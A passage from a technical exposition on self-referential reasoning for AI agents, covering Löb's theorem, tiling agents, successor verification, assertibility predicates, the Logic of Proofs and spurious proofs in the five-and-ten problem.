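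Induction on κ shows that T_κ is sound:

- **κ = 0.** The new axioms all begin "if κ > 0", so they are trivially true. The axioms of PA are true as well, so everything T_κ proves is true when κ is 0.
- **From k to k + 1.** Suppose everything T_κ proves is true when κ is k. When κ is k + 1, the new axioms say that if T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(k). This is exactly what we have just supposed. So the axioms are true when κ is k + 1, and so is everything that follows from them.

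T_κ can't carry out this induction itself. It needs a notion of truth for T_κ, which a stronger theory such as ZF can supply.

Now suppose a parent controls the valve that fills a tank, and each step takes one minute. "Safe for κ minutes" means that the tank doesn't overflow during the next κ minutes. The agent carries out an action b only after proving in T_κ that if it carries out b, the tank will be safe for κ minutes. At 12:00 the parent considers building a successor with the same theory and the same rule, and argues as follows:

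1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to show. Suppose κ > 0.
2. Building the successor takes until 12:01. The valve stays shut, so the tank doesn't overflow in that minute.
3. At 12:01 the successor either keeps the valve shut for good, which is safe, or carries out some action b. In the second case, it has proved in T_κ that b keeps the tank safe for κ minutes from 12:01.
4. By the new axiom, b keeps the tank safe for κ − 1 minutes from 12:01.
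5. The first minute and the following κ − 1 minutes make κ minutes from 12:00.

The parent has its proof, so it builds the successor. At 12:01 the successor can approve an identical agent of its own by moving every time in the argument one minute later. Each act of trust uses up one unit of κ, but the minute that has passed offsets this, so the chain can continue.

Since the theorems of T_κ are true for every κ, a designer can substitute any number for κ and conclude that the tank is safe for ten minutes or a million years. The agents can't draw this conclusion, because T_κ doesn't even prove κ > 0. Soares explains that the agents think their theory might be inconsistent after step κ. This doesn't affect their decisions, because their goal doesn't cover anything after that step.

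The main drawback is that the goal has to fit this pattern. A designer has to divide it into separate time steps, and it is hard to require that something happen "eventually". *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* is about agents that maximize expected utility, and objects that such agents could prove nothing useful about the utility of the first κ steps without knowing anything about κ. The post tries to let κ range over infinite ordinals instead, but its author later found a mistake in the proof. The soundness argument has to step back from κ to κ − 1, and some ordinals, such as ω, have nothing immediately before them. Soares mentions a different ordinal version by Fallenstein that can express goals like "do this eventually, but you have a while before you must choose a deadline".

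### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Soares described a related technique, "model polymorphism", in a technical report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced. Later that year, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the technique in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*. They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can make general statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects.

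The implementation uses two copies of the logic. People prove theorems in "outer HOL", including theorems about "inner HOL", a formal description of the same logic. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) recounts that Kumar and collaborators had already defined in HOL4 what it means for something to be provable in HOL. They had also proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model (every structure that satisfies its axioms). But this wasn't enough to infer φ from "inner HOL proves φ", because a symbol might have different meanings in the model and in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds a suitable model and proves that each symbol in φ has the same meaning in both. It consists of about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

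Building the model requires an assumption that HOL can't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a "strongly inaccessible cardinal", an infinite size so large that the usual ways of making bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. Proofs in inner HOL can't use this assumption. If the designer lets proofs in inner HOL assume one such cardinal, outer HOL has to assume two. In general, trusting proofs that assume n of these cardinals requires assuming n + 1, so this is another countdown, in which each successor can assume at least one fewer cardinal than the agent that trusts it.

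Model polymorphism replaces the fixed number n with a variable t. Fallenstein and Kumar use the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, verifying that mechanism once is enough. If updates may change it too, each version must be able to trust proofs about later versions.

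Let C(t) mean that there are t nested cardinals of the required kind, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system demands a proof that

for every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v).

The software produces a theorem that if inner HOL proves this, then

for every t, if C(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal, but the original system only has to show that it is safe for t + 1 updates when C(t + 1) holds. Installing v uses one update, and the theorem covers the remaining t. The new version can use the same theorem for its own replacement.

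All of this still assumes C(t) for every t. Set theorists can justify that from a stronger assumption, the existence of a "Mahlo cardinal", which they often study but can't prove from the standard axioms. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some assumption of this sort will remain. The operating system was only an illustration. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs for a placeholder safety property and left building a working self-modifying system to future work. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes it worth returning to self-modifying systems, provided that each modification comes with a proof.

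### Proving that a proof will exist

Vladimir Slepnev proposed a much smaller version of the problem in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Somebody asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code X can read, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Slepnev lets X use an oracle to check whether PA proves a sentence, so the time needed to search for proofs doesn't matter.

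A program can win by taking the chocolate and accepting no successors, or by accepting only exact copies of itself. But the first program can never improve, and the second would reject a copy with a harmless change to its code. A better program would accept any successor it could prove safe.

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), Payor shows where the obvious version of this goes wrong. Call X "good" if every chain of accepted successors starting from X, however long, contains only programs that take the chocolate. It follows that X is good exactly when it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Now let Bot 1 take the chocolate and accept Y whenever T proves that Y is good. To accept itself, Bot 1 would need a proof that it accepts only good successors, which means that T would have to prove, for every Y,

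□good(Y) → good(Y).

This is the Löbian obstacle again, but with a program that refuses chocolate instead of the wrong pair 3, 5. Bot 1 therefore rejects itself, even though it wins if T is sound.

Slepnev had considered letting X accept Y whenever PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins". X then accepts itself, because "if X wins, then X wins" is trivial, but it also accepts everything else. Suppose PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins" for some Y. Then X accepts Y, and because a winner accepts only winners, Y wins if X wins. PA can formalize this argument for any Y, so by Löb's theorem it proves "if X wins, then Y wins", and X accepts Y.

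Slepnev's solution counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X takes the chocolate and accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can still accept itself, and it also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. X wins because PA is sound. X can't lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on. The earlier Löbian argument fails because if X accepts Y and X can't lose in n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose in n steps, one fewer than the argument requires. The step count plays the same role as κ in Fallenstein's theory.

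Payor's solution changes the definition of "good" instead. Call X "certified" if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably certified:

certified(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □certified(Y).

The word "certified" appears on both sides, but on the right it is inside □, where it can refer to the code of the formula, so the diagonalization lemma supplies such a property. Let Bot 2 take the chocolate and accept Y whenever T proves that Y is certified. To decide whether Bot 2 accepts itself, we put it into the definition. Bot 2 takes the chocolate, so it is certified exactly when, for every Y,

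□certified(Y) → □certified(Y).

This is trivially true and T proves it, so T also proves that Bot 2 is certified, and Bot 2 accepts itself. Bot 1 had to show that its future proofs would be correct, but Bot 2 only has to show that whenever it accepts a successor, it will have a proof about that successor, and it knows this from its own code.

The definition of "certified" contains a provability claim, as did the failed condition Ψ for the registers. But a certified program has to take the chocolate whatever anybody proves, whereas Ψ allowed a proof of Ψ in place of a correct answer. T can refute "Y is certified" for any Y that refuses the chocolate, so as long as T is consistent, Bot 2 never accepts such a program directly.

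The rest of the chain depends on T being sound. If Bot 2 accepts Y, then T proves that Y is certified. Because T is sound, Y really is certified, so Y takes the chocolate and accepts only provably certified successors, and the same reasoning applies to each of those. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a consistent theory can wrongly prove that it is inconsistent, and such a theory proves □φ for every φ. Bot 2 would then accept a program that takes the chocolate itself but hands over to a successor that refuses it.

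Bot 2 also accepts Bot 1 and every successor that Bot 1 accepts. A commenter under Payor's post worried that many properties might fit the definition of "certified" and that bots using different ones would reject each other, but then withdrew the objection. If two properties both fit, a proof that they are equivalent would make their right-hand sides equivalent, and so make the properties equivalent. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that they are equivalent. This is an advantage over accepting exact copies. Unlike Slepnev's rule, Payor's doesn't compare the successor with its parent. Payor credits the idea to a suggestion from 13 years earlier and calls the solution brittle because it relies on adding a layer of proof just before the successor does its own proof search.

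A slightly different successor is enough to break it. Let Bot 3 take the chocolate and accept Y whenever T proves that a proof of "Y is certified" exists. If T is sound, such a proof really does exist, so Bot 3 is as safe as Bot 2. But to accept Bot 3, Bot 2 would have to prove, for every Y,

□□certified(Y) → □certified(Y).

If Y refuses chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that implication only if it proves □⊥, the statement that T is inconsistent. A sound theory never proves this. So Bot 2 rejects Bot 3, because it can't infer that a proof exists from a proof that one exists.

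## An agent told that a proof exists but not shown it

Payor's bots hand over the whole task, but an agent can also keep control of every action and use a second program only to search for proofs. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* begins with such a machine. Suppose the machine may open a valve only after it has established a sentence A, such as "opening the valve for ten minutes won't make the tank overflow". It builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory T as the machine but can't operate the valve. The assistant later reports that it has proved A, but doesn't send the proof.

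The machine has read the assistant's code and knows that the assistant is a correct theorem prover, not a trained model that guesses whether a sentence is provable. The assistant's report therefore establishes □A, that A is provable. But the machine's rule requires A itself, and deriving A from □A takes an instance of the soundness schema, □A → A, which the machine can't simply assume. So it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

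An agent's own reasoning engine raises the same problem. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* describes an agent that must choose between two boxes and could save energy by guessing. To show that its engine is worth running, the agent seems to need the statement "if the engine concludes that the first box is better, then the first box is better". By Löb's theorem, a consistent engine can prove this only if it can prove that the first box is better. A commenter objected that the agent can compare the results of reasoning and guessing, as it would for any other choice. That works if the agent can predict what the engine will conclude, but making that prediction requires the same reasoning the engine would do.

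### Letting "provable" license an action

Weaver first considers changing the machine's rule but not its theory. Under the new rule, whenever A permits an action, so do □A, □□A, □□□A and so on. The machine can then open the valve on the assistant's word.

The new rule also helps a machine that has no assistant but can prove that a proof exists without being able to write it down. In *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Buss describes Rohit Parikh's 1971 result that PA has theorems whose shortest proofs are vastly longer than the shortest proofs that they are provable. One such theorem can be built from a huge number N with a short description, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The diagonalization lemma gives a sentence P that is equivalent to "P has no proof of N symbols or fewer".

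If P had a proof that short, PA could check it and so refute P, which would make PA inconsistent. So P has no such proof, and P is true. PA can prove P by going through every possible proof of up to N symbols, but any proof of P has more than N symbols, and the observable universe has no room for it. A proof of □P, on the other hand, takes only a few pages:

1. Either P has a proof of N symbols or fewer, or it doesn't.
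2. If it does, P is provable.
3. If it doesn't, P is true, and a finite search would confirm this, so P is provable.

Under the old rule, the machine could never act on P. Under the new rule it can act immediately.

Logicians have studied adding a rule like this to PA. Henk and Pakhomov (2016), in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, call it Parikh's rule, which allows φ to be inferred from □φ. The rule gives PA no new theorems, though it makes some proofs much shorter. But PA can't prove that the rule adds no theorems.

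The rule can fail badly in a theory that is consistent but unsound. *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov, 1999) gives the example of PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but it proves its own inconsistency and therefore □φ for every φ. Suppose T in the two-register example is this theory. Under the old rule, the machine would never write 3 and 5, because T refutes OK(3, 5) and, being consistent, cannot also prove it. Under the new rule, the machine needs only a proof of □OK(3, 5), which T provides, so it could write them and lose $1,000.

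The machine can't justify the new rule in T either. It would have to prove □□φ → □φ for every φ, which is the kind of implication Bot 2 needed to accept Bot 3. A designer can add the missing principle to T, but the enlarged theory then needs a principle of its own, and so on. Artemov points out that a theory that could verify this whole sequence would contain every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this check". No program can list the theorems of such a theory.

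Even with the new rule, the machine can prove statements that should permit an action but don't. Suppose it proves "A, or A is provable" but can't tell which. If T is sound, A is true in either case. Weaver, who credits this version of the problem to Cameron Freer, notes that the machine may be unable to prove A, □A, □□A and so on. For example, let A be "T is consistent". An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so T proves "T is consistent, or T proves that T is consistent". But if T is sound, it can't prove either half separately.

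The designer could add "A ∨ □A" to the list of permitted grounds, then "A ∨ □(A ∨ □A)", and so on. If T is sound, each addition is safe. But a single self-referential condition meant to cover the whole list would be Ψ, which would let an agent write any pair of numbers. Ignoring the boxes also fails. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Dropping "PA proves" from both halves gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

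### From every instance to the general claim

The assistant might instead report on infinitely many cases. Let F(n) be "the tank doesn't overflow in minute n", and suppose the assistant has shown that, for each n, T proves F(n). The machine now has "for every n, □F(n)", but its rule requires "for every n, F(n)". Letting the rule accept □A in place of A doesn't help, because □(for every n, F(n)) requires one proof that covers all the minutes, and the assistant has promised only a separate proof for each.

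A theory can prove every instance of a claim without proving the claim itself. Weaver's example is "the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s", which a computer could perhaps verify for each n even if there were no general reason for it to hold. In the machine's case, T also proves that every instance is provable, yet it still doesn't prove the general claim. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a theory could always go from proving that every instance is provable to proving the claim itself.

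Weaver proves that none can, provided that the theory is consistent, includes PA and has axioms that a program can list. The argument replaces the tank with a statement about T:

1. Let F(n) be "n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in T".
2. If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite check confirms this, so T proves F(n).
3. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(n).
4. T can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so T proves "for every n, □F(n)".
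5. If T could move to the general claim, it would prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

This seems to conflict with the 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which presented descending trust as meeting the requirement. In Herreshoff's sequence, Wₙ contains the soundness schema for Wₙ₊₁, so if Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ proves every instance of a general claim, Wₙ proves the claim itself. But the requirement was about a theory's own proofs, and Weaver's argument applies to each Wₙ as to any other theory. An agent in the sequence can therefore generalize from what its successor can prove case by case, but not from what an exact copy of itself can prove.

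The report is much more useful if the assistant also says which axioms it needed. For any finite list W of PA's axioms and any formula F, PA can prove that, for every n, if F(n) is provable from W, then F(n) is true. So if PA also proves that every F(n) is provable from the same list W, it can conclude that F(n) is true for every n. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, credits this observation to Elijah Gadsby.

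The same reasoning works for a single sentence. If an assistant reports that A is provable from the first million axioms of PA, a machine that reasons in PA can conclude A without any change to its rule. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because those axioms form a weaker theory than PA. However, an assistant limited to those axioms can trust only assistants with still weaker theories, so each further delegation requires a weaker theory. The machine's theory also needs induction for its whole vocabulary, including the words for valves and tanks.

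This remedy doesn't work for Weaver's example because of step 3. If n coded a contradiction, the proof of F(n) would use whatever axioms the contradiction used. PA can't rule this case out, so someone reasoning in PA can't fix a finite list of axioms in advance.

A limit on the number of lines can also be enough, however long the lines are. Parikh proved in 1973 that if every instance of a general claim has a proof of at most k lines, for one fixed k, then the general claim has a proof too. As Buss explains, the result concerns a version of PA whose axioms and rules follow finitely many patterns. Without this restriction, one could choose axioms that give every theorem a very short proof.

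### A proof in hand

A machine that holds a proof doesn't need the soundness schema. For any particular number n, PA proves

Prf(n, φ) → φ,

or "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". Artemov shows this by running the proof checker on n. If the checker accepts, n decodes into an actual proof of φ, so PA proves φ and therefore also "if Prf(n, φ), then φ". If the checker rejects, PA proves that n doesn't code a proof of φ, and the implication holds because its first half is false. Gödel had noticed the same fact by 1938, in a lecture that stayed unpublished until 1995.

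PA therefore proves the implication for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it can prove that it does. The statement □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that the implication holds for every n. So the soundness schema is an example of Weaver's problem: PA can prove that every instance is provable, but it usually can't prove the general claim.

This helps only if the machine has the number itself. From a description such as "the number in the assistant's memory", it can conclude only that some number exists. Even a description that picks out one definite number, such as "the first proof of P", may be useless. The first step of the argument is to run the checker on that number, which the machine can't do here because the proof is too long to write out.

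The Logic of Proofs, which Sergei Artemov developed in the 1990s, turns this into a general system. In place of □F it has formulas t:F, which mean "t is a proof of F". As *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014) sets out, it has three operations for building new proofs from old ones, along with the principle that ordinary provability lacks:

- **Application.** If s proves F → G and t proves F, then s·t proves G.
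- **Sum.** If s proves F or t proves F, then s + t proves F.
- **Proof checker.** If t proves F, then !t proves that t proves F.
- **Explicit reflection.** If t proves F, then F.

Application and the proof checker correspond to D2 and D3, but each has an explicit term for the proof it produces. *A Logic of Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Knowledge Transfer)* (2012) describes "!" as a program that takes a proof and returns a second proof that the first is correct.

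Explicit reflection is safe because a sentence that mentions one proof can be proved by another. Suppose a sentence M is equivalent to "t is not a proof of M" for a particular t. If t did prove M, PA could check t and so refute M, which would make PA inconsistent. So t isn't a proof of M. PA can confirm this by checking t, and this check gives a proof of M. The new proof is a different number from t, so there is no contradiction. With □ in place of t, M would rule out every proof of M, including the new one.

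In 1933 Gödel proposed a modal logic of provability, now called S4, in which □F → F is an axiom. Its □ can't mean "provable in PA", because PA would then prove its own soundness. Artemov showed that every theorem of S4 becomes a theorem of the Logic of Proofs when suitable proof terms replace its boxes, and that these terms can stand for actual proofs in PA. *On Two Models of Provability* (Artemov 2012) treats this logic and GL as complementary. GL describes what an agent can conclude from knowing only that a proof exists, and the Logic of Proofs describes what it can do with proofs it can name.

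The difference affects how an agent should store its plans. If it keeps only a note that c → G was proved, it will later have to reason from □(c → G). If it also keeps the proof t, it can run the checker again and recover c → G. An agent that stores fifty plans with their proofs can approve the instruction "tomorrow, carry out any of these fifty", because it can check each proof today. It still can't approve an instruction to carry out a plan it hasn't yet proved.

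An agent may also want to store shortcuts, new rules of inference that save it from repeating long arguments. Artemov recommends accepting a shortcut only if the agent has a program that turns proofs of the premises into a proof of the conclusion, and a proof in T that the program works. The agent can then expand any argument that uses the shortcut into an ordinary proof. It isn't enough to show that the conclusion is provable whenever the premises are, because the agent would again have to infer φ from □φ.

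To support a claim that F(n) holds for every number n, the assistant can similarly supply a routine s that writes out a proof of F(n) for any given n, along with a proof in PA that s always works. Artemov calls this a "selector proof". If the machine only has to show that the valve is safe in the current minute, it can run s every minute and check the proof it writes. This gives PA no new theorems, and the machine still can't approve in one step a plan that covers every minute.

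Artemov goes further and argues that such a routine can prove PA's consistency within PA. The routine takes a number n and proves that the first n axioms of PA are consistent. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA still doesn't prove the single sentence ¬□⊥. Whether this counts as a consistency proof depends on the definition, but it should do little to reassure a cautious designer, because Weaver's steps 2 and 3 already describe a routine that proves, for any n, that n doesn't code a contradiction, and that routine would work equally well in an inconsistent theory.

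### Assertible but not yet true

Weaver's own solution adds a new predicate to the theory. A sentence is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in some particular formal theory. Write ■A for "A is assertible". This may sound too vague for mathematics, and Weaver's answer is to give exact axioms. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B. "For every n, F(n)" is assertible exactly when each F(n) is, and similar axioms cover "and" and "or". The most important axiom, called capture, is

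A → ■A.

Weaver doesn't take the reverse, ■A → A, as an axiom, because it would guarantee every justification at once, including any that relied on the axiom itself. Weaver also doesn't assume that "■A or not ■A" always holds.

A version of the liar paradox shows why both omissions are necessary. Let L be equivalent to ¬■L, so L means "L is not assertible". If L is true, capture gives ■L, but the definition gives ¬■L, a contradiction. So L is false, and capture gives ■¬L. If ■L → L were an axiom, the falsity of L would imply ¬■L, which would make L true. If "■L or ¬■L" were an axiom, either half would lead to ■(0 = 1). Without these axioms, the argument stops at ¬L.

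Now take a theory T that extends PA, and let T■ be T with the new predicate, its axioms, induction for the larger vocabulary, and an axiom stating that all of these axioms are assertible. Weaver proves two theorems about T■:

1. T■ proves the single sentence "every theorem of T■ is assertible". It also proves that the consistency of T■ is assertible.
2. If T is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, T■ proves none of A, ■A, ■■A and so on.

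The first theorem uses an argument inside T■ that goes through an arbitrary proof line by line. The axioms of T■ are assertible, and each step leads from assertible sentences to an assertible one. The part about consistency reuses Weaver's earlier argument. T■ proves that it can prove "n doesn't code a contradiction" for every n, so each of these sentences is assertible. The axiom for "for every" then makes it assertible that no number codes a contradiction. The second theorem uses an argument from outside T■. Weaver sorts false sentences into stages, with ■A counted as false one stage after A, and shows that no theorem of T■ appears at any stage.

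The machine's new rule is that whenever A permits an action, ■A permits it too. It can then act on all four kinds of report:

| What the machine has proved | Why ■A follows |
|---|---|
| The assistant has a proof of A | Every theorem is assertible |
| A has a proof too long to write | Every theorem is assertible |
| Every instance of A is provable | Each instance is assertible, so the general claim is too |
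| A, or A is provable | A is assertible in either case |

The machine can now affirm its own reasoning in one sentence, and if T is sound, it will never act on a false sentence of arithmetic. But it may not learn that A is true. Weaver's predicate meets all three derivability conditions (D1 and D3 both follow from capture), so Löb's theorem applies to it. T■ therefore proves ■A → A only when it already proves A. If T is consistent, T■ also can't prove that any sentence is unassertible, because its axioms would still hold if every sentence were assertible. So the machine can't reject a dangerous plan by proving that "this plan is safe" is unassertible. The machine also still needs T to be sound. If T is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", for example, T■ proves ■(0 = 1).

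An assistant that may open the valve itself is a harder case, because it has to approve all of its future judgments at once. Weaver's simplest advice is not to let the assistant act. For designers who still want it to act, Weaver describes a chain of agents with decreasing numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, .... The first agent acts only after proving that its action leads to the goal G with κ₁ copies of ■ in front. It knows that its successor will act only on a proof of the same thing with κ₂ copies. Whatever the successor proves is assertible, which adds one more ■ and makes κ₁ copies, so the first agent can build the successor.

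Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but any single proof uses only finitely many of the κs, so no contradiction arises. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and admits that the construction is "nonstandard". The construction closely resembles Fallenstein's use of κ, except that the agent loses a layer of assertibility at each step instead of a minute of guaranteed safety. Weaver assumes without proof that versions of the two theorems hold for this larger system.

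### Changing the description of provability

Weaver leaves Löb's theorem in force and changes what the machine may act on. Another approach describes the machine's proofs with a predicate that breaks one of the derivability conditions. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) discusses several such predicates, including a simple one by Andrzej Mostowski. Mostowski's predicate counts n as a proof of φ only if n isn't a proof of a contradiction, so T trivially proves that no contradiction is "provable" in this sense. The predicate satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2. The agent might have acceptable proofs of A and of "if A, then 0 = 1", but when it combines them, the result doesn't count as a proof of 0 = 1.

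Rosser's predicate counts a statement as provable only if it has a proof and its negation has no smaller one. No version of this predicate satisfies both D2 and D3. Depending on how the designer sets up the proofs, it may satisfy only D2, only D3, or neither.

Solomon Feferman changed the description of the axioms. *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) gives a version of his definition, in which the axioms of PA are arranged in a list and an axiom counts only if it belongs to some consistent initial part of the list. PA proves that each finite part is consistent, so every axiom counts, and the predicate picks out exactly the theorems of PA. PA can also prove that the axioms that count never lead to a contradiction, since any proof uses only finitely many of them, and they all lie in a consistent part. Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. D3 normally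 holds because a finite check can confirm a proof, but under Feferman's definition the check would also have to confirm that a set of axioms is consistent, which no finite check can do.

These predicates can help an agent if the successor really runs the modified test. Suppose that before accepting a proof of OK(m, n), the successor searches all smaller code numbers for a proof that OK(m, n) is false. The parent can prove that this successor will never write 3 and 5, just as T can prove that 0 = 1 isn't provable in Rosser's sense. This is sound, but the parent has to check every code number below that of some proof that OK(3, 5) is false. That search is hopelessly long, and the parent has to repeat it for every wrong pair.

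If the successor uses ordinary proofs, the parent gains nothing by describing them with Rosser's or Feferman's predicate. The description is accurate, but to use it the parent would have to prove that whatever is provable in the ordinary sense is also provable in the modified sense. T already proves that 0 = 1 isn't provable in the modified sense, so if T also proved that implication, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

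A designer can also change the description without breaking any of the conditions. Henk and Pakhomov study "slow provability", which allows stronger induction axioms only once an extremely fast-growing function has produced the corresponding values. The function always produces them, so slow provability has the same theorems as PA, but PA can't prove this. Slow provability meets all three conditions, so Löb's theorem still applies to it.

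*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, by Seth Ahrenbach, gives up D3 for both knowledge and belief. The agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. Löb's theorem no longer follows, but both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, along with the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Write KQ for "the agent knows Q", and let Q be equivalent to "the agent doesn't know Q":

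1. If the agent knows Q, then Q is true, so the agent doesn't know Q. Therefore the agent doesn't know Q.
2. That is equivalent to Q, so Q is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows Q, which contradicts step 1.

This argument doesn't use D3. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents should include self-referential sentences, and both logics are inconsistent when Q is included. To show that Löb's theorem doesn't follow, the paper describes small models in which it fails, but those models contain no sentence like Q.

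The rules for belief are less demanding than those for knowledge because they don't require beliefs to be true. On their own, they require the agent to believe every theorem, draw conclusions from its beliefs, and never believe both a sentence and its negation. Feferman's predicate satisfies all three, so the rules are compatible with self-reference. But an agent can follow them and still have false beliefs. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" also has a Feferman predicate, and an agent reasoning in this theory can prove that its beliefs never contradict each other while wrongly believing that PA is inconsistent.

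## An agent that proves things about its own next action

So far, Löb's theorem has mostly kept agents from proving what they needed. It can also supply a proof that leads an agent to a bad choice, even when the agent's theory is sound. This can happen when an agent compares its options by proving what follows from each. The agent will take only one of them, and its theory may prove which one.

### The five-and-ten problem

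An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* gives it a simple program and a theory T that contains the code of both the agent and its small world. The agent spends a long time searching T for proofs of sentences of the form

if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if it takes 10, it gets y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The world pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

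It seems that no such proof could exist, so the agent should end up with $10. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds this proof, or another one with x greater than y, so the agent takes 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take 10. In standard logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
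5. So if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The proof is valid and S is true. S is true because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved S. Researchers call such a proof "spurious". Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof stays valid and the agent never takes the $10, so it never finds out what it would have received.

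Step 2 requires a search long enough to reach the proof and a program that takes the 5 on the basis of a proof but the 10 only by default. In some presentations, the agent searches only for a proof of S. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such an agent isn't trying to maximize anything, since its designer has told it to wait for one arbitrary sentence. The objection is fair for those versions, but the problem also arises for agents that evaluate each action separately.

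Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent of this kind. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents whose surroundings may depend on how they make decisions.) The agent has an oracle that tells it whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves would follow. Then it takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose it asks about 5 first when it evaluates taking 5, and about 0 first when it evaluates taking 10. PA can then reason as follows:

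1. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10.
2. Then PA also proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", because anything follows from a false assumption. The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for taking 10.
3. The world's code shows that taking 5 yields 5. The agent asks about 5 first, so it records 5 for taking 5.
4. The agent therefore takes 5, and doesn't take 10.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10.

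Step 2 would fail if the agent asked about a payoff of 10 first when evaluating the action of taking 10. The argument also fails if PA can't prove the order of the questions, because knowing that a proof exists isn't enough to know that the agent will act on it. Benson-Tilsen shows that this agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it asks about for each action.

An agent that looks for short proofs first does well in the simple world, where a very short proof shows that taking 10 yields 10. But suppose the world runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the $10. A non-spurious proof has to include the steps of the whole computation, while a spurious proof can leave them out, because the spurious proof is about an action the agent doesn't take. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, warns that a designer could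 accidentally end up with a spurious proof by having the agent look first at actions likely to have short proofs.

The main example in that post matters more for verified plans. In it, the agent checks a proof it receives from a separate program and acts on the proof if it is valid. The program searches only for a proof that taking 5 is best and discards everything else. If it finds such a proof, the agent takes 5, which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent loses $5 even though its proof checker worked perfectly. Rejecting every invalid proof therefore doesn't protect an agent from whoever chooses which valid proofs it sees.

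### A car that takes the slow route

A route planner could fail in the same way. Suppose an autonomous car can take a fast route and arrive at 1 p.m., or a slow one and arrive at 2 p.m. It has a map and an accurate model of its own program. The model is useful because the way the car drives affects its arrival time. If it takes right turns very slowly, for example, it should prefer a route with few of them.

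The planner considers three arrival times for each route (1, 2 and 3 p.m.), which gives nine sentences of the form "if the car takes the fast route, it arrives at time x, and if it takes the slow route, it arrives at time y". It shuffles the sentences and looks for a proof of each in turn, moving on if no proof of up to a million characters works. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier time in that sentence.

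By chance, the first sentence gives 3 p.m. for the fast route and 2 p.m. for the slow one. If this sentence has a proof, the car takes the slow route and arrives at 2 p.m. The half about the fast route is then true because the car doesn't take it. So the sentence is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, so the car takes the slow route and the passenger arrives an hour late.

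Limiting the length of proofs isn't enough to make the car safe. The car stops searching at a million characters, whereas Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. The car can show only that if the sentence has a proof within the limit, then it is true, and the ordinary theorem doesn't apply to that statement. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources. The car's choice therefore depends on whether the spurious proof fits within the limit. If it doesn't, the planner moves on, and it may reach the correct sentence and take the fast route. A designer could try to choose a limit that allows legitimate proofs and excludes spurious ones, but in a complicated world the legitimate proofs may be longer.

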